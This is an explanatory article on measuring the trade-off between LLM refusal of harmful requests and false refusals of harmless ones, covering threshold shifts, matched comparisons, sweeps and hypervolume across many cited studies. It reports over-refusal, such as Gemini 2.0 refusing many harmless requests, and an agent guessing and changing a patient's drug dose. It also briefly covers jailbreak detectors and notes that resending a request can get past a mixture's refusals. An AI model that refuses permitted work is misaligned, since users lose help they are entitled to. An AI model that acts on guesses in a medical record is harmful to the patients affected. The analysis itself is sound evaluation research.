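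Google has described its Gemini models shifting toward refusal and then back. According to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.0 was substantially safer than Gemini 1.5 but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer of them, and warned that this could affect the model's automated safety scores. Staff reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged them to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative writing.

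This account seems to describe a refusal threshold that fell with Gemini 2.0 and rose with Gemini 2.5. But it gives no pair of refusal rates, so the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may also have changed. It suggests that the safety gain from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0 came partly from refusing more harmless requests, and that a modest fall in safety scores for Gemini 2.5 would not by itself show that the model had become worse at recognising harm.

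### Training that moves the threshold

Researchers in these comparisons had to infer a threshold shift from its effects. Dong and colleagues tried to cause one on purpose and checked what else changed. Their test, FlipAct, concerns the decision to act rather than refusal. Each of its 1,880 main questions is whether it would be wise to use a particular tool in a particular physical situation. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but not in a dangerously wet one, so the answer depends on the situation as well as on knowing what a humidifier does.

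FlipAct also measures how strong the case for acting is. A fixed rule gives each question a score from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, and "Yes" is correct only when the score is above zero. The researchers then fit this curve to a model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

Here ΔU is the score and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope a measures sensitivity and corresponds to d′. The crossing point τ is the score at which the model answers "Yes" half the time, and it corresponds to the criterion. A model with a τ of +2 has too high a threshold for acting.

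The researchers first steered five models by adding a direction that separates each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers. They measured the effect on When2Call, a separate test of whether a model should call a tool. All five became more likely to act. Mistral-24B's behaviour changed the most, with tool calls rising from 37% to 55% of the examples and accuracy falling by about 3 percentage points.

They then made the shift permanent in four models by distillation, training each model to match the output probabilities of a steered copy of itself on half of the FlipAct questions. For comparison, they also trained the original models directly on the correct answers. The table shows the results on the other half of the questions, averaged over three seeds.

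| Model | Slope a: before | After distillation | After training on answers | Crossing point τ: before | After distillation | After training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

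Distillation moved the threshold τ a long way but did not significantly change the slope. Accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points because all four models had been too reluctant to act. Training on the correct answers raised the slope in every model, brought τ close to zero and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. Evidence of a threshold shift therefore does not rule out a real improvement in discrimination, since a training method can produce both.

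The slopes stayed stable partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity roughly constant in the steered copy. The experiment therefore shows that a nearly pure threshold shift is possible, which is how they present it, but not that steering usually leaves sensitivity unchanged. A real change in slope can also fail to reach statistical significance. A further test ruled out slope changes larger than 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, but it was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B.

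Better evidence comes from five other benchmarks, where the researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on any threshold. AUC is the chance that a model leans more strongly towards acting on a randomly chosen case where it should act than on one where it should not. After distillation, all four models' AUCs stayed within 0.02 of their original values on all five benchmarks.

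One result from this check shows that a single pair of rates can be misleading. QuestBench tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's d′ on QuestBench rose by 0.72 and its balanced accuracy by 4 points, which would normally suggest better discrimination, but its AUC fell by 0.012. The rise in d′ came from a large threshold shift combined with unequal spreads in the two groups of scores, the problem that Rotello and Chen warned about. This increase in d′ is more than three times the gap of 0.21 that Gupta and Tanwisuth found between kinds of prompt, so threshold shifts could have caused some of those differences too.

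These results only partly apply to refusal. None of the benchmarks in the distillation experiment measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and much of the shift on FlipAct was a growing preference for the word "Yes". When the researchers reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the effect changed sign. On When2Call, which has no "Yes" answer, the distilled models still moved towards acting, but c fell by only 0.04 to 0.07.

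Readiness to act and readiness to refuse may also be largely separate inside a model. When the researchers removed the parts of the steering direction associated with refusal, flattery and general engagement in three of the five steered models, more than two thirds of the effect remained. FlipAct therefore provides little evidence about how much ordinary safety training moves the refusal threshold. It is more useful for showing that a threshold-free score such as AUC can reveal a shift that looks like an improvement when measured by d′.

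*DataShield* (2026) examines refusal itself and describes a shift in the opposite direction, in which fine-tuning a model on harmless instructions can make it comply with harmful requests more often. The researchers compared the model's internal activations on harmful prompts before and after such fine-tuning. Scores for the model's willingness to comply and for how harmful it perceived the prompts to be both rose, though one might have expected the second to fall. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separable in the activations, and the paper concludes that the model could still tell them apart but had become more inclined to comply.

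That explanation is plausible, but a model's activations can contain information that its refusals do not use. Its refusals may therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts less well than before, even if its activations still separate them easily. Confirming a threshold shift would require refusal rates on both kinds of prompt, before and after the fine-tuning, at more than one threshold. If only the threshold had moved, false refusals would have fallen as harmful compliance rose, and restoring the old threshold would bring back the old safety level with no more false refusals than before the fine-tuning.

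## How can two models be compared at the same operating point?

Researchers can test for a threshold shift by comparing the two models at settings where both refuse the same share of harmless requests. If the new model still fulfils fewer harmful requests, a greater readiness to refuse does not fully explain the improvement.

Many papers skip this test. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) points out that refusal rates on harmless and harmful requests move in opposite directions and are hard to compare across methods. It then combines the two rates into an F1 score, which changes with the threshold, as Youden's J does.

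### The procedure

Suppose the invented team from the first section tries a new method and gets 15% false refusals and 4% harmful compliance. The old method's second model had 6% and 10%, so harmful compliance has fallen by 6 points while false refusals have risen by 9. A matched comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose the kind of harmless requests that the claim is about. Split both these and the harmful requests into a tuning set and a test set.
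2. Measure the new model's false-refusal rate on the tuning set.
3. Adjust the baseline until it refuses the same share of the same harmless requests.
4. Fix both models' settings and measure both rates on the test set.
5. Repeat with the roles of the two rates exchanged, matching harmful compliance and comparing false refusals.

The old method's third model also had 15% false refusals, with 5% harmful compliance, so the new method's real advantage is 1 point of harmful compliance, not 6. To compare the methods at equal harmful compliance instead, the team would have to push the old method down to 4%, which might raise its false refusals to about 20%. The new method's advantage would then be about 5 points of false refusals. The two figures differ because the old method's curve is nearly flat here, so a small safety gain adds many false refusals.

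Two defences that flag the same share of curated prompts may flag very different shares of real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At the same thresholds, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on which language model it monitored. When they reset another detector's threshold on Llama 2 to flag 5% of real prompts, the average share of attacks it caught fell from 95% to 71%. A match at 0% on very easy prompts is even weaker evidence that two defences will match in use.

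The test set is necessary because a setting that gives 15% on one set of prompts will give a slightly different rate on another set. Small mismatches can matter a great deal. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection of one family of attacks rose from 11% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. It is safer to run the baseline at two settings, one just below the new model's false-refusal rate and one just above, and to report every rate with its uncertainty.

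### What researchers can adjust

The cleanest way to adjust a model's operating point is to change the threshold of a separate filter that screens requests. This does not change the model's answers or how the filter ranks requests by harm. But the filter can only add refusals to the model's own, so it cannot reduce the false refusal rate below what the model has without it.

Developers can also train a model to have an adjustable refusal threshold. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that began with a special marker for either refusal or answer. The finished model assigns a probability to the refusal marker before it replies, and the developer inserts that marker whenever the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining, so the developer can try many and keep the one that gives the desired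 false-refusal rate.

This control affects more than safety, because the model had learned to refuse for five kinds of reason, including incomplete questions and requests for its personal opinions. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Refusals of unsafe requests were already at 99.5%, so the larger increases came in the other four kinds. A separate marker for each kind gave finer control, and Jain and colleagues used these markers to raise refusals of two kinds while false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

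Of 323 replies that began with the answer marker, a judge model classified 46 as refusals, so the marker does not guarantee an answer. Researchers should therefore match models on the replies themselves, and some false refusals may remain at every threshold.

Training with the markers also improved the model before anyone adjusted a threshold. On the same data, false refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%, and correct refusals rose in all five categories. Retraining a baseline to add this threshold control may therefore improve it, so a paper should report the retrained baseline separately from the original.

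Steering strength can also be adjusted to bring two models to the same operating point, but stronger steering can damage ordinary answers. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AlpacaEval to compare models with various defences against the same models undefended. Models with any of the five steering defences won between 38% and 50% of the comparisons, where 50% is parity. Models with two other defences, which change how the model chooses each word, won less than 3%. Matching the models on refusal rates alone would not have revealed this damage.

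A system prompt is often the only control a closed model offers. It is coarse, since nobody can write a prompt that produces exactly 15% false refusals. Changing the prompt can also affect d′ somewhat, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found.

The share of refusals in the training data is the slowest control to adjust, because each new share requires another training run. Adjusting it can also change which requests the model refuses. When Jain and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about events too recent for them to know, refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to about 15%. Adding similar, answerable questions to the training data prevented the increase.

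### The mixing test

Sometimes researchers have only a few fixed baselines, none close to the new model's operating point. Suppose baseline A has 5% false refusals and 20% harmful compliance, baseline B has 25% and 4%, and the new model has 15% and 13%. Neither baseline beats the new model on both rates, so the new model appears to be on the frontier.

A system that flips a coin to send each request to A or B would average their rates, giving 15% false refusals and 12% harmful compliance. It would match the new method on false refusals and fulfil fewer harmful requests, so the new method does not improve on what A and B already offer. Matching on harmful compliance leads to the same conclusion, because sending a random 44% of requests to B gives 13% harmful compliance with 13.75% false refusals, compared with the new method's 15%.

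The test is informative even if nobody builds this system. The table shows the sum of the two error rates, first with equal weights and then with harmful compliance counted twice.

| System | False refusals | Harmful compliance | Equal weights | Harmful compliance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 5% | 20% | 25 | 45 |
| Baseline B | 25% | 4% | 29 | 33 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 15% | 12% | 27 | 39 |
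| New method | 15% | 13% | 28 | 41 |

A has the lowest total with equal weights, and B has the lowest when harmful compliance counts double. The new method never has the lowest total, whatever the weights. The coin flip always beats it, and because the coin flip's total is the average of A's and B's, at least one of them does as well as the coin flip. Provost and Fawcett show more generally, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, that a classifier is never the best choice for any costs or mix of cases if it lies on the wrong side of the straight lines joining the best available classifiers on a graph of the two rates.

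This rule assumes that the harm from errors rises in proportion to their number. A developer who cannot accept more than 15% false refusals would have to rule out B and might sensibly prefer the new method to A.

Passing the mixing test is only weak evidence of an advance, because mixing is a poor way to reach an intermediate point. If A and B are the same model at two thresholds, with equally spread scores, the model's d′ is about 2.45. A threshold between the two would give 15% false refusals and about 8% harmful compliance. A new method with 15% false refusals and 10% harmful compliance would improve on mixing but be worse than the original model at that intermediate threshold.

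Random mixing would also be a bad system to deploy, because a user can resend a refused request. If A fulfils a harmful request and B refuses it, a user who sends it five times to an even mix of the two has a 97% chance of reaching A at least once. Against a persistent user, the mixture is therefore only about as safe as A. Ordinary models already have some of this weakness, because their output is partly random. Jain and colleagues ran 1,379 requests five times each through a model trained without their markers. For 19% of the requests, the model refused on some attempts and answered on others.

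### When no match is possible

If researchers cannot usefully adjust a closed model, they can adjust the other model to match it. This fails when both models are closed and a system prompt has little effect, as with the Claude Opus 4.7 service in *RefusalBench*. If one model is better on both rates, it is a Pareto improvement on the other for those prompts, but if each is better on one rate, researchers cannot tell from the results which has the better trade-off curve.

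The same reasoning applies when a baseline is adjustable but cannot reach the new model's false-refusal rate. Suppose the baseline's settings give false-refusal rates of 10% to 30%, and the new model's rate is 3%. If the new model also has lower harmful compliance than the baseline at every setting, it is better on both measures across the tested range. If its harmful compliance is higher, the two models may be at different points on similar curves.

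Researchers can make a closed model refuse more by blocking some of its answers at random. Suppose a closed baseline has 4% false refusals and 10% harmful compliance, and a new model has 10% false refusals and 7% harmful compliance. Blocking about 6% of the baseline's answers raises its false refusals to 10% and lowers its harmful compliance to 9.4%. The new model does better than that, but random blocking is a weak comparison. If the baseline's scores for harmful and harmless requests were equally spread, a lower refusal threshold would give it 10% false refusals and 4% harmful compliance, which beats the new model. The comparison is inconclusive unless the baseline's owner can run the baseline at that threshold.

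### A precedent from algorithmic fairness

Researchers have run a large test of this kind on fairness methods. A model that predicts income from census data may make more errors for one racial group than for another. A method from 2016 reduces the gap by giving each group its own decision threshold. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it with more elaborate training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked such claims by training 11,000 models across 11 set-ups and six datasets.

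Earlier comparisons of the threshold method with its competitors had two faults. Researchers usually required the threshold method to equalise error rates exactly but let its competitors leave a gap, and so keep more accuracy. The methods being compared also often started from different underlying models, some more accurate than others.

To correct the first fault, Cruz and Hardt worked out how to choose thresholds that allow any given gap, so they could compare accuracy at equal gaps. To correct the second, they took models trained for fairness and reset their thresholds to maximize accuracy alone. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good a model's underlying scores are. They chose the thresholds on one set of data and measured the results on another.

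For each dataset, they then took the most accurate model after unprocessing and varied only its group thresholds. At every size of gap, it matched or beat all the other models, allowing for statistical uncertainty, so the elaborate methods had no remaining advantage in trading accuracy for fairness. But on three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had itself come from fairness training. That training had apparently produced better scores, which is the equivalent of better discrimination in a safety study.

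The datasets were all tables of survey answers, for which standard methods probably produce nearly ideal scores. Refusal training may have much more room to improve a language model's ability to recognise harm. The study therefore shows the risk of unmatched comparisons, but doesn't imply that changing the threshold is always enough.

### Two recent papers

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called SSRFT. It fine-tunes a model mostly on questions about personality and values, answered in the character of a kind and honest person. Another 240 examples show this character refusing harmful requests. The baseline is standard fine-tuning on the same amount of text, consisting of ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests. The table shows each model's average harmful compliance on five benchmarks and the share of XSTest's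 safe prompts it fully answered.

| Original model | Harmful compliance: standard | Harmful compliance: SSRFT | Safe prompts answered: standard | Safe prompts answered: SSRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% | 14.4% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 7.7% | 1.8% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3% | 8.7% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 22.2% | 18.8% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
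| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9% | 3.5% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

SSRFT beats the baseline on both measures for Gemma and Llama, so those comparisons need no matching. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two rates of harmful compliance happen to be almost equal, and SSRFT answers many more safe prompts. These results are good evidence that SSRFT is better than this particular baseline.

These results do not show that SSRFT makes a model safer without making it less helpful. Pang and colleagues left the original models out of the XSTest comparison because those models already answered most harmless requests. The SSRFT models fully answered only 36% to 66% of the safe prompts, so the drop in helpfulness from the original models could be large.

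The omission matters most for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where SSRFT answers more safe prompts than the baseline but also fulfils more harmful requests. The original model complied with 7.5% of harmful requests. If it also fully answers more than about 81% of the safe prompts, some random mixture of the original and the baseline would beat SSRFT on both measures. Running XSTest once on the original model would show whether it does.

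Dang and colleagues compare their defence, TERM, with seven others. TERM monitors how widely a model spreads its attention while generating a response, relative to the spread while processing the prompt. If the spread stays unusually wide, TERM weakens or reverses the contribution of one of the model's layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced harmful compliance from 61.9% to 3.0% across seven kinds of attack, and false refusals from 5.6% to 1.4%. AdaSteer, the strongest of the other defences, had rates of 8.1% and 2.1%. TERM also had the lowest average for both errors on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

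TERM beats every competitor on both rates, so it also beats every mixture of them and passes the mixing test. A threshold shift alone could not have reduced both errors. But the main comparison shows each competitor at only one setting. Dang and colleagues describe their evaluation settings as matched, meaning that the prompts, decoding and grading are the same, not that the false-refusal rates are equal.

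The experiments varied only TERM's own settings. On Llama, false refusals on XSTest ranged from 1.2% to 6.0% across twelve combinations of two of these settings. The main comparison uses the combination that gave 1.2%, and XSTest supplies half of its false-refusal score, so TERM may have benefited from a favourable choice of settings. The evidence supports the claim that TERM beats the other defences as configured, but not that it would beat them however they were tuned.

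A comparison with AlphaSteer, another steering defence, shows why tuning could matter. On Gemma 2, AlphaSteer had 0.7% harmful compliance and 20.8% false refusals on XSTest, against 10.8% and 5.2% for TERM. The paper subtracts false refusals from the share of attacks blocked, which is Youden's J in percentage points, and this gives TERM 84.0 and AlphaSteer 78.5. But a rough calculation of d′ favours AlphaSteer, at about 3.3 to TERM's 2.9. If that estimate held at a higher threshold, AlphaSteer could match TERM's 5.2% false refusals with about 5% harmful compliance. The estimate assumes equal spreads and averages very different attacks, so it should be tested by running AlphaSteer with weaker steering.

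TERM could even do worse than a plain threshold shift on some other models. On Qwen3-14B, it reduced harmful compliance from 27.3% to 20.9% but raised false refusals from 2.9% to 7.4%. The combined score still rose by about 2 points. Under the same assumptions, making the undefended model refuse more readily until its false refusal rate reached 7.4% would have reduced harmful compliance to about 15%.

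## What does a sweep over settings show that one point cannot?

A matched comparison shows which of two methods does better at one false-refusal rate, but the result can reverse at another rate. Developers who adopt a new method may want a stricter or more permissive model than the one its inventors tested. A sweep covers a range of operating points, so it can show where the new method is better and where it is not.

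Researchers can vary many settings that trade safety against helpfulness:

- The weights on two training objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.
- The share of safety examples in the training data, as in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment with 100 to 2,000 examples.
- The strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original.
- The strength of steering, or of mixing in another model's predictions.
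- The length of training.

Researchers can vary steering and mixing strengths without retraining the model. They can also compare training lengths by saving copies of the model during a single run. The other settings usually require a new training run for every point. *Panacea* (2024) avoids this for objective weights by training one model that takes the weights as an input. It tests eleven weightings of helpfulness against harmlessness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

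### Reading two curves

Suppose the team compares its old method with three new ones, A, B and C. The table shows harmful compliance at each false-refusal rate, so lower numbers are better.

| False refusals | Old method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| 6% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| 15% | 5% | 3% | 6% | not reached |
| 35% | 2% | 1% | 5% | not reached |

Method A beats the old method at every rate tested, which is the strongest result a sweep can give. *Panacea* reports the same pattern across three seeds, with its method's curve beating that of an earlier method that averages separately trained models.

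Method B's curve crosses the old one between 6% and 15% false refusals. Testing only at 6% would make B look like an improvement, while testing only at 35% would make it look much worse. B is the better choice for a developer who can accept only a few false refusals, and the old method is better for one who needs very low harmful compliance. Curves also cross in practice. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) compared methods for training on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, and in one of its plots the curves of all the methods intersect.

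Method C overlaps with the old method only from 2% to 6%. C is better in that range, but the team does not know how it would do at 15%. A developer who needs harmful compliance of 5% or less cannot get it from C at any tested setting.

These readings are fair only if the team swept the baseline as widely and tuned it as thoroughly as the new method. The baseline's sweep should extend past the new method's operating points on both sides. Giving both methods the same learning rate does not tune them equally, because a rate that suits one may be poor for the other.

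The team should also decide which settings to run, and how to choose among them, before looking at the test results, and then report every setting it ran. A plot of only the best points leaves out the failures, and a method tried at many settings is more likely to get a good result by luck, as the next section explains.

### What weighted sums miss

The most common sweep trains a model to maximise a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights w and 1 − w. Researchers repeat this for several values of w. Suppose training could produce only three models, each scored from 0 to 1 on both qualities.

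| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at w = 0.2 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

No model beats another on both scores, so all three are on the frontier. But Q never has the highest weighted sum, because it scores 0.55 at every weight, while either P or R scores at least 0.60. Trying more weights would not change this, because the best model is R when w is below 0.5 and P when w is above it.

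Maximising a weighted sum cannot find Q because Q lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line from P to R. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states that, in general, this method can find only points on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the achievable points. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that when the whole frontier curves inwards, only its two ends can be optimal, whatever the weight.

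In the mixing test, a coin flip between P and R would average 0.60 on both scores, which beats Q. The dent therefore matters most to developers who need a single model, perhaps because users could get around a random mixture's refusals by resending requests. If such a developer requires at least 0.5 on both scores, Q is the only choice. The developer could find Q by training for the most helpfulness while keeping harmlessness at 0.5 or above.

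It is less clear whether real frontiers have such dents. *ParetoHqD* says that they may arise in training language models, while *Panacea* reports smooth curves that bulge outwards, in line with its theoretical result. A gap in a published sweep could also mean that the weights were too far apart. Testing more weights in between would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A sweep over training weights

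*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* tries to improve on the ordinary weighted sum. At each training step, the ordinary method computes the change to the model that would best serve each objective, then adds the two changes in proportion to their weights. If they conflict, the total can improve the heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other. The new method, RACO, adds a correction towards a change that serves both. It also limits each objective's share of the correction to that objective's weight, which keeps the lower-weighted objective from dominating.

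One test trained models to write summaries that were good and short. These objectives conflicted in 60% of the training pairs, where the better summary was the longer one. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO and two baselines all improved the quality score of Llama 3.1 8B, but only RACO also improved its conciseness score.

The safety test covered four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with weights on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.8. The paper reports that RACO achieves a better trade-off than either baseline, but that when harmlessness has a high weight, RACO is slightly less harmless than the baselines and substantially more helpful. The baselines may therefore reach a level of harmlessness that RACO does not, as the old method does in the comparison with method C. A developer who needs that level might prefer a baseline.

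In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1 judged pairs of replies, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won more than half of its comparisons against each baseline on all four models. With a weight of 0.2, it won only 48% and 46% against the two baselines on Gemma 3 4B Instruct. If the paper had reported only the results at 0.8, RACO would have appeared to beat both baselines on every model regardless of the weight.

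These win rates compare the methods at equal weights, but the same weight, such as 0.2, can produce a stricter model with one method than with another. A judge that puts harmlessness first will tend to prefer the stricter model. The curves are better evidence because a reader can look for a baseline model as harmless as a RACO model and compare their helpfulness.

Part of RACO's advantage could come from better tuning. RACO has an extra setting for the size of its correction, and the researchers chose its value separately for different groups of models, from 0.4 to 0.8. The paper describes no similar search for the baselines. In the summary test, values from 0.35 to 0.45 gave similar results, but that range is much narrower than the one used across models.

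### One control, two tests of false refusal

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) present AlignBeam, a way to make an unsafe model safer without retraining it. A small, safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, helps choose the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply, and the unsafe model writes the rest. AlignBeam produces three candidate replies this way, and a small judge model picks the safest. The setting α controls the safety-trained model's influence over these first tokens, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

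The table shows their sweep of α on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model without safety training. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is a collection of harmful requests. The last row gives d′, calculated from the AdvBench and OR-Bench rates.

| Refusal rate | Original model | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5% | 41.2% | 81.0% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| HarmBench | 13.8% | 28.1% | 59.9% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
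| OR-Bench hard subset | 15.1% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| XSTest | 6.7% | 5.6% | 16.4% | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Raising α from 0.10 to 0.50 more than doubles refusals of harmful requests. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset rise by only 2.4 percentage points, so a team using only that test could conclude that the extra safety came with almost no loss of helpfulness. Refusals on XSTest, however, rise from 5.6% to 24.4%. A caption in the paper describes both tests as flat, but the text says that XSTest follows α more closely.

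The XSTest result may overstate the loss in helpfulness. Chawla and colleagues used 450 prompts, the size of the full collection, which includes 200 unsafe contrast prompts. If their refusal rate covers all 450, some of the extra refusals are correct. Counting refusals on the 250 safe prompts separately would show how many.

The rise in d′ from 0.1 to 2.4 shows that α is more than a refusal threshold, as expected, since a larger α gives more influence to a model that has learned to recognise harmful requests. A low α makes the combined model both more permissive and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Increasing α from 0.50 to 0.75 changes very little, so extra points would be more informative between 0.10 and 0.50.

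Points from different experiments do not always belong on the same curve. With α at 0.50 and the other main settings unchanged, the XSTest refusal rate is 24.4% in this sweep but 40.0% in the paper's main results. Three runs with different seeds gave 40.0%, 40.0% and 45.6%, so the seed is unlikely to explain the gap. Anyone who added a point from the main results to the sweep could mistake this gap for an effect of α.

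Chawla and colleagues also compare AlignBeam with LlamaGuard, a separate filter model, and claim a substantially better balance between safety and over-refusal. They swept AlignBeam but tested LlamaGuard at only one setting. Readers can check the claim using a second AlignBeam sweep, which varies the number of opening tokens that the safety-trained model influences.

| Method | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | OR-Bench hard subset refused |
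|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBeam, 6 tokens | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% |
| AlignBeam, 20 tokens | 97.3% | 79.6% | 32.4% |
| LlamaGuard, screening prompts | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.5% |

With six tokens, AlignBeam has far fewer false refusals than LlamaGuard but also refuses fewer harmful requests, so the two could be at different points on similar curves. With 20 tokens (and α raised to 0.85), AlignBeam's false-refusal rate is only about 2 points below LlamaGuard's, while LlamaGuard's refusal rate on HarmBench requests is almost 19 points higher, so LlamaGuard appears well ahead in this region.

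LlamaGuard might also be ahead at AlignBeam's usual setting. If its scores for harmful and harmless requests had equal spreads, LlamaGuard would still refuse about 96% of the HarmBench requests at a more permissive threshold that gave 22.3% false refusals. This is a rough estimate, which a sweep of LlamaGuard's threshold would test. On these figures, the claim of a better balance is not well supported.

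### A trend line is not a frontier

In the study of agents described in the first section, safety tended to fall as helpfulness rose. Plaut released the first version in March as *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

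Plaut trained each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, NeMo 12B, Phi 4 and Qwen 2.5 7B) with DPO in five ways: for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for safety then helpfulness, for helpfulness then safety, and for both at once. Plaut repeated this with two strengths of regularisation and three seeds. The experiments took about 400 GPU-days, at roughly 20 GPU-hours per run, so a sweep can take a lot of compute when every point needs its own training.

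The test was ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools that an agent tries to use. Two evaluator models scored the agents' actions from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. In one task, a user asked the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but did not specify the new dose. The original Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the model asked for the dose rather than refusing the task, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

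The order of training made a large difference. When safety training came first, an average of 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training. When helpfulness training came first, only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained with weaker regularisation and 4% with stronger.

Yet all these kinds of training, including training for both goals at once, produced results near the straight line mentioned in the first section (R² = 0.77). This does not prove that the line marks the limit of what is possible.

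Better operating points exist on the same test. GPT-5 mini, one of the two evaluators, gave GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training data, 2.48 for helpfulness and 2.19 for safety. It gave Phi 4, the best of the four original models on both scores, 2.16 and 1.28. Qwen 3 32B, the other evaluator, also scored GPT-5.1 as much safer than Phi 4 (2.51 to 1.74), but slightly less helpful (2.60 to 2.69).

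A trend line also differs from a frontier because it runs through the middle of the results, so many runs do better than the line, whereas a frontier follows the outer edge. Even the outer edge of Plaut's runs would show only what DPO achieved with these four models and this data. Training for both goals at once used only about 2,100 or 3,600 preference pairs, depending on the evaluator, compared with more than 10,000 for either goal alone. Plaut compensated with extra passes through the data but acknowledges that the shortage may explain the unimpressive result.

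The March version described the results as lying near a "linear Pareto frontier". The August version instead reports a negative linear correlation, and its title changes the claim that safety training "persists" to "may persist". The new wording is more accurate because it describes the runs without implying that nothing better is possible.

### One number for a whole curve

Papers that compare many curves often reduce each one to its hypervolume. On a graph of two scores, where higher is better on both axes, each operating point covers the rectangle between itself and a chosen reference point. The hypervolume is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), the measure originated as a way to assess optimisation algorithms.

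Suppose the first score is the share of harmless requests that a model answers, the second is the share of harmful requests that it refuses, and the reference point is (0, 0). One method produces models at (0.90, 0.50) and (0.70, 0.80). The first model covers an area of 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, and the second adds 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, for a total of 0.66. Another method produces models at (0.98, 0.40) and (0.60, 0.90), which together cover 0.392 + 0.30 = 0.692.

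The rival has the larger hypervolume, but no model in either set beats a model in the other on both scores, so neither set dominates the other. A developer who wants at least 0.70 on both scores must choose the method with the smaller hypervolume.

If one set of points dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume, a property that *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) calls strict Pareto compliance. The rival's larger area therefore proves that the other method does not dominate it, but not that the rival dominates the other method.

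The choice of reference point can reverse the ranking. One plausible choice is (0.5, 0.5), the score of a model that refuses half of all requests at random. The models at (0.90, 0.50) and (0.98, 0.40) then add no area, because neither exceeds 0.5 on the second score. The first method now covers 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 and the rival covers 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives another example, where moving the reference point changes the result from 44 against 40 to 48 against 49.

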